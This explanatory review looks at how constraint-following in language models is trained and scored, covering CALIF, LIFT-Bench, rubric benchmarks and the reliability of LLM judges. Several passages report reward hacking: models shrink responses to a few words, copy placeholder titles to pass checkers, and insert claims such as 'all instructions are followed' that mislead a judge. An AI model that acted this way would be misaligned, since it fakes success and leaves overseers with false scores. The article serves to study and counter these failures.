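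Across the five set-ups, CALIF reached an average pass rate of 34.64%, and quality was 4.59, slightly above the 4.51 before training. On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by 0.28 points. This suggests that most of the 2.05-point loss under checker-only training was avoidable. However, CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and the prompts it fixed may have been easier.

CALIF also did better than checker-only training on three tests in which an LLM judge answers questions about each response's content and form. It beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training beat them in 14. Six of those 14 came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning, so checker-only training doesn't harm every model equally.

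CALIF kept only about 43% of the gain in pass rate that checkers alone had produced. The lower limit, ℓ₀, may be one reason. If the original model ignored a hard constraint, its answer looks like an ordinary reply and sets a high ℓ₀. A response that gives every fifth word in French could hardly reach that limit, so it would miss the bonus even if it was as good as the constraint allows.

CALIF also preserves the original model's quality but barely improves it, and 4.59 out of 10 is still low. When Yoon and colleagues gave the bonus for an LLM judge's approval instead, quality was higher than with CALIF in three of four comparisons, but compliance was lower in all four. The judge used the same grading prompt in training and evaluation, which probably raised the quality scores of the models trained with it. For a developer who can run a judge during training, the choice between the two methods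 is fairly close.

### Constraint training and mathematics

Training on constraints can also change how a model does unrelated work. Wei and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They rewarded one version for correct final answers to mathematics problems and the other for full compliance with constraints from IFTrain's 29 types. They then sampled many responses to each test prompt.

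Constraint training made correct mathematical answers much rarer. On a fixed set of problems, the share for which every sampled answer was wrong rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. The models had stopped showing their work. On competition problems, "Answer" became the most likely first token for both models, although its probability had been only about 1.9% and 0.4% in the original models. The models then had to answer before doing any reasoning, as with a JSON format that puts the answer field first. The training may have favoured direct answers because every extra sentence is another chance to break a constraint.

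The constraint-trained models kept at least some of their problem-solving ability. When the researchers forced them to open with a step-by-step phrase, both solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts. Preparing a model with 50 step-by-step solutions before constraint training only delayed the shift to direct answers. After 70 training steps, the best-prepared version opened with a direct answer 3.3% of the time, but by step 100 it always did.

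Mathematics training had a mixed effect on how well Qwen3-8B-Base followed constraints. Its average success rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts it passed at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. After training, there were more prompts that it either always passed or always failed. An ordinary pass rate, based on one response per prompt, would show only the improvement.

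Training on one reward changes which successful responses a model still produces often enough for later training to find them, an effect Wei and colleagues call "support reshaping." GRPO learns only from prompts where some of the model's responses score better than others. When the researchers switched a constraint-trained model to mathematics, the share of problems with both right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The model always solved 47.7% of the problems and never solved 50.8%, which left almost none to learn from. When the researchers trained on mathematics first, constraint training then undid much of the progress in mathematics. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also gave the smallest gains in compliance.

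Constraint training can do little or no damage. The Tülu model's school mathematics score fell by only 1.1 points after it, perhaps because the model had already learned to answer users' questions, or because the problems were easier. Wei and colleagues also tested a separate constraint-trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base on MathIF. It answered 37.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 35.9% for the original. They ran each training configuration only once, so another run could give a different result.

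### Reading a trained model's pass rate

If the checker is right, a pass still shows that the response meets the constraint, which is enough for some uses. Failures are informative too. After training on IFEval's own constraint types, the Tülu model met 99.2% of the constraints on detectable features but only 89.3% of those on length. Either length is still hard for the model, or some of the checks are faulty.

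Once a model has been trained to raise the pass rate, an evaluator can no longer assume that a passing response is a serious attempt at the request. Testing on new constraint types doesn't solve this. IFBench's types were new to the models that Yoon and colleagues trained, but response quality on it still fell, because the checkers for new constraints don't test whether a response answers the request either. The pass rate is also a poor basis for comparing a model trained on checkers with one that wasn't, since part of the gap may come from the first model more often sacrificing answer quality to meet the constraints.

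Guo and colleagues suggest a separate test for this, using prompts that allow a shortcut. One prompt requires a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A model can pass the bracket check by returning `<<title>>` itself, but a second program detects the copied placeholder. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which a model takes the shortcut. It reached 65.7% for a 7B model trained with a reward from scripts alone. The judge of the user's intent reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A version trained without that judge scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate.

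The trap prompts are not used in training because a model rewarded for avoiding their traps could learn to avoid only those. They detect only the shortcuts that someone thought of, such as copied placeholders and repeated letters, so a reply like "config" might go undetected.

Developers can also watch other scores while the pass rate rises. *Tulu 3* (2024), which reports early RLVR runs on constraints, recommends evaluating the model at several points during training, because the model can overfit when the training data resemble the test. Response length is even easier to measure. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell by more than two thirds under checker-only training and more than tripled under the growing likelihood bonus. A large change in either direction is therefore a good reason to read some of the responses that passed.

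## How can a test score both the constraints and the content?

To catch a reply like "config", a test has to look at the content of the response as well as its form, which usually means adding an LLM judge to the checkers. There are four common designs:

| Design | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for compliance and quality | Compliant responses of poor quality | One or more ratings per response | Which part of the request the response neglected |
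| Gate: a minimum condition for any credit | Unusable responses, such as text in the wrong language | Little, if a program can apply it | Weak answers that clear the minimum |
| Rubric: yes-or-no questions on form and content | Specific omissions | Writing the questions, and a verdict on each | Anything that no question covers |
| Constraints tied to sections of a document | Where in the document a requirement fails | An outline, and questions for each section | How well the document works as a whole |

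### Separate scores

Yoon and colleagues used this design to compare frontier models on IFBench. With about 300 prompts and three LLM judges, it requires about 900 ratings per model, and also running the same requests without constraints doubles that number. Microsoft AI's (2026) report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 gives benchmark scores alongside evaluations in which people compare responses from different models.

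If a test reports the two scores separately, the pass rate stays comparable with older results, and a biased judge distorts only the quality score. But readers can't tell from two averages how many responses are both good and compliant. If half of a model's responses pass and half are good, anywhere from 0% to 50% could be both. A joint score like MathIF's measures this share directly by counting the responses that are both correct and compliant. For open-ended requests, evaluators must first decide which rating counts as good.

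### A gate

*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, uses an Arabic version of IFEval that distinguishes explicit instructions, such as a word count, from implicit ones, which users don't state but expect a model to follow. A response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, makes no sense or repeats itself excessively, however many explicit constraints it meets.

A program can fairly reliably recognise the wrong language or a phrase repeated fifty times. Incoherence is harder to detect, and *Jais 2* doesn't explain how its scripts do it, although it says the test needs no human or LLM judge. The gardening text would probably pass such scripts, since it is fluent English without repetition. The intent check that Guo and colleagues used in training is stricter and should reject it.

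A gate also makes the pass rates harder to interpret. Falcon-H1 7B passed 77.1% of the English prompts but only 31.9% of the Arabic ones. Its per-constraint rate in Arabic was 3.5 points higher than its whole-prompt rate, compared with a difference of 8.9 points for Jais 2 8B. The gate could explain these results if it rejected many of Falcon's responses, because a rejected response fails all its constraints at once. But *Jais 2* doesn't report how many responses were rejected, so Falcon may instead have missed more of the explicit constraints. The report also gives two whole-prompt rates for Jais 2 8B in Arabic, 53.0% in the text and 58.2% in a table.

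Gates can also save money. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial modelling, each rubric begins with a condition that filters out fundamentally invalid submissions, so the LLM judge doesn't have to grade them on the 5 to 11 categories that follow.

### Rubrics

A rubric for the Raymond prompt could keep the three constraints and also check whether the text is about Raymond III, mentions his regency, and mentions Hattin. An accurate 280-word summary would meet five of the six criteria and score 83%, while the gardening text would meet three and score 50%. If a response had to meet all six, both would score zero.

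The main rubric benchmarks handle this choice differently. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, describe the size and make-up of three older ones:

- InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, including questions on content. Its score is the share of questions answered yes.
- FollowBench makes a prompt harder by adding one constraint per level. It reports how often a model meets all the constraints, what share it meets on average, and how many levels in a row it passes, starting from the easiest.
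- ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with about four constraints each. Rules check some of the questions and GPT-4 answers the others.

A model can look better or worse depending on the measure. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B met 68.3% of FollowBench's constraints on average but met every constraint in only 53.8% of cases. It passed an average of 2.54 levels in a row.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of these tests, because a response passes only if it meets every criterion. Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. It includes only prompts on which a model's final response had broken an instruction. The prompts cover complex single requests, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and system prompts.

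One rubric concerns a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria include whether there are five to eight hikes, whether each trail name is bold, italic and underlined, and whether the hikes are ordered from shortest to longest. The example response bolds the names but doesn't italicise or underline them, so it meets six of the seven criteria and scores zero.

That rubric has no question about whether the trails exist or the walking times are right. He et al. deliberately avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy. A response with invented trails could therefore pass, so a high AdvancedIF score doesn't show that the content is true.

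In November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average on AdvancedIF at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the complex single requests, 73.9% of the conversations and 72.8% of the system-prompt tasks. Scores now seem higher. The top score on Mercor's *AdvancedIF* leaderboard is 86.7%, and LLM Stats lists MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0%. These scores are comparable with the older ones only if they were produced with the same judge and all-or-nothing rule.

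Longer rubrics leave models more room for improvement. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), frontier models passed between 0% and 40.4% of tasks. The test's public prompts have 10 to 40 criteria each, so part of the difficulty is that a response has to meet many criteria at once.

Good rubrics are also expensive. Models can write rubrics, but *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did about 26% better with ones written by people. The gap was similar for small and large judges, so a stronger judge doesn't make up for a poor rubric.

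### LIFT-Bench: constraints tied to sections

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues built at AI21 Labs, asks a model to write a document from a topic and an outline. Each constraint applies to one section. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the section "History and Significance" must:

- explain what the championships mean to the ice hockey world;
- describe their origins;
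- use the word "tournament" at least three times;
- be in German.

Programs check the last two constraints, and an LLM judge checks the first two. The judge sees only the relevant section, rates it from 1 to 5 for the constraint in question, and passes it at 4 or above. The score for the document is:

```
score = 0.1 × share of outline checks met
      + 0.9 × share of all other constraints met
```

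The outline checks, which make up 10% of the score, test whether the headings match and whether each section contains a paragraph. Goldstein and colleagues call the other 90% "content", but it also includes word counts, languages, capitals and emoji. By their formula, filler text could score 0.55, although they say that a document which meets every formatting constraint without meaningful text would score close to zero. The filler would get 0.1 for passing the outline checks and 0.45 for passing every other constraint that programs check, if those are half of the remaining constraints, as in the ice hockey section.

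The benchmark has 784 tasks in ten sets. Eight sets are structured, with an outline and constraints on individual sections. The other two are "flat", meaning that they have no outline and every constraint covers the whole response, as in IFEval. Goldstein and colleagues ran 17 models eight times on each task. These are eight of the results:

| Model | Structured tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
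| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The best models score near 0.95 on structured tasks, but none exceeds 0.85 on either flat set. The flat tasks have far fewer constraints, and the gap remains for nearly all models among tasks with ten constraints or fewer. One possible reason is that a rule such as "write in capitals" has to hold for every line of a flat response but for only one section of a structured one. Conflicts between constraints may also contribute, since the process that generates the tasks doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another.

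Flat tasks may not mainly measure how capable a model is. GPT-5 nano, a small, older model, ties with GPT-5.5 and beats Claude Fable 5 on flat tasks, but it is far behind both on structured ones.

A structured score of 0.95 is also not a whole-prompt pass rate, which would usually be much lower for documents with this many constraints.

Tying constraints to sections lets us test whether a section gets worse when other parts of the document become more demanding. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added constraints elsewhere, in up to three steps. Each step lowered the section's score by 1.5% for GPT-5.5, 0.4% for Kimi K3 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

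The design doesn't need experts, because a language model writes the outlines and the constraints. But it covers only document drafting. When the test uses an outline, no judge reads the whole document, so two sections could contradict each other and both receive full marks.

### Training on LIFT-Train and on IFTrain

The same process produced LIFT-Train, a training set of 34,258 tasks that uses the LIFT-Bench score as the reward. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on it and, for comparison, on IFTrain, whose reward comes only from checkers. After 180 steps the scores were:

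| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mostly improved scores on its own kind of test. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since neither set imitates those tests. LIFT-Train did slightly better there, but its gains of 0.9 and 0.3 points are small enough to be chance. It also barely raised the IFBench score, so there is little evidence that it teaches a general skill.

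The evidence on reward hacking is much clearer. Under IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390, while the reward reached its maximum. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still earned a reward of at least 0.8. No response did so under LIFT-Train, where the median length stayed between 389 and 534 words.

Tasks that ask for a document should produce longer responses, so Goldstein and colleagues also trained on the flat tasks alone, which are more like IFTrain's prompts. Responses didn't collapse there either. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, but the result supports their view that rewarding content prevents the collapse. CALIF has the same aim but doesn't use a judge.

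### How reliable are the judges?

Rubrics and LIFT-Bench both depend on an LLM judge's verdicts. To test theirs, Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. According to the labels, the response met the constraint in 227 cases and broke it in 78. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 score of 0.73, a measure that combines two rates:

- precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind, such as "met", that are right;
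- recall is the share of the actual cases of that kind that the judge finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect judge, and it is low if either rate is low. The published figure is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of verdict:

| Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint met | 83.1% | 97.4% | 0.90 |
| Constraint broken | 84.6% | 42.3% | 0.56 |

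The average doesn't show how often the judge missed violations. It passed 45 of the 78 responses that broke the constraint, but wrongly failed only 6 of the 227 that complied. The sample may have a larger share of difficult cases than the benchmark, because the researchers selected it partly by an earlier judge's verdicts. Still, a judge that misses more than half of the violations will make weak models look better than they are.

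The judge performed considerably better when it was given only the relevant section. When Gemma was given the full prompt and the whole document instead, it wrongly passed 68 of the 78 failures, and its F1 score fell to 0.54. This is a good reason to tie constraints to sections, whatever weights the score uses.

AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, had a similar F1 score of 0.723 against human labels, though on different data. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrongly failed criterion is enough to reject a whole response. AdvancedIF averages about 7.6 criteria per prompt, so a judge that wrongly failed just 2% of the criteria a response had met would reject about 14% of perfect responses.

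Many LLM judges do badly on hard cases. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,452 rubric questions on which four LLM judges had disagreed twice. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped set the reference labels. Those labels are imperfect too, since people agreed with them in 85% of a sample that included easier cases. Newer judges would probably do better, and ordinary cases are easier.

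The judge's accuracy also depends on how it receives the questions. On a mixed set of easy and hard cases, GPT-4.1 was 82.2% accurate when it answered one question at a time and gave its reasons first, and 70.4% accurate when it answered the whole list at once. However, using a separate call for each criterion in AdvancedIF would take about 12,400 calls per model instead of 1,645.

Absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from one small model, and the share of criteria judged as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges answered one question at a time and gave their reasons first, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge on ComplexIF's rubric tasks moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but left the ranking almost the same. Comparing models'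 scores is therefore fairly safe only when they come from the same judge.

Models can also learn to exploit a judge during training. In early experiments by He and colleagues, a model began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a high reward. He and colleagues report that they solved the problem by training a judge on human verdicts and adding two criteria to every rubric, one against such statements and one against responses that break off mid-sentence.

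### Two models with the same pass rate

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, each with a different contract. The model must write a section called "Key facts" and a section called "Explanation", with exactly those headings and at most 100 words of explanation. Programs check the headings and the length. People check whether the facts are right and whether the explanation is clear to someone without legal training. Two invented models produce these results:

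| Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Headings exactly as required | 100 | 80 |
| Explanation within 100 words | 80 | 100 |
| Facts correct | 95 | 85 |
| Explanation clear | 45 | 95 |

Each model breaks one of its two constraints on 20 prompts, so both have a whole-prompt pass rate of 80% and a per-constraint rate of 90%. The four designs would report the following, with invented quality ratings and the assumption that the requirements fail independently:

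| Design | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores: pass rate and quality | 80% and 5.5 out of 10 | 80% and 8 out of 10 |
| Gate for language and coherence | 80% | 80% |
| Rubric, share of criteria met | 80% | 90% |
| Rubric, all four criteria met | 34% | 65% |
| LIFT-Bench's weights | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The gate makes no difference because both models write coherent text in the right language. Every other design puts model B ahead.

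For a writing assistant, B is the better choice. Its explanations are clear in 95% of cases, compared with 45% for A, and a user can correct a heading in seconds. The user would still have to check the facts, since B gets them wrong more often than A.

A data-extraction pipeline, however, needs model A. The software finds the "Key facts" section by its heading, copies the facts into a database and ignores the explanation. It gets correct data only when both the heading and the facts are right, which happens in 95% of A's responses but 68% of B's. A company that chose by any of the totals in the second table would either see no difference or pick the wrong model. To choose correctly, it would need the results for each requirement, which a rubric or a score by section can provide.

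Those results depend on the judge's accuracy. If an LLM judge with the error rates from LIFT-Bench's validation replaced the human judges, it would report clear explanations in about 76% of A's responses instead of 45%. B's figure would stay at about 95%, so the gap between the models would shrink from 50 points to about 20.
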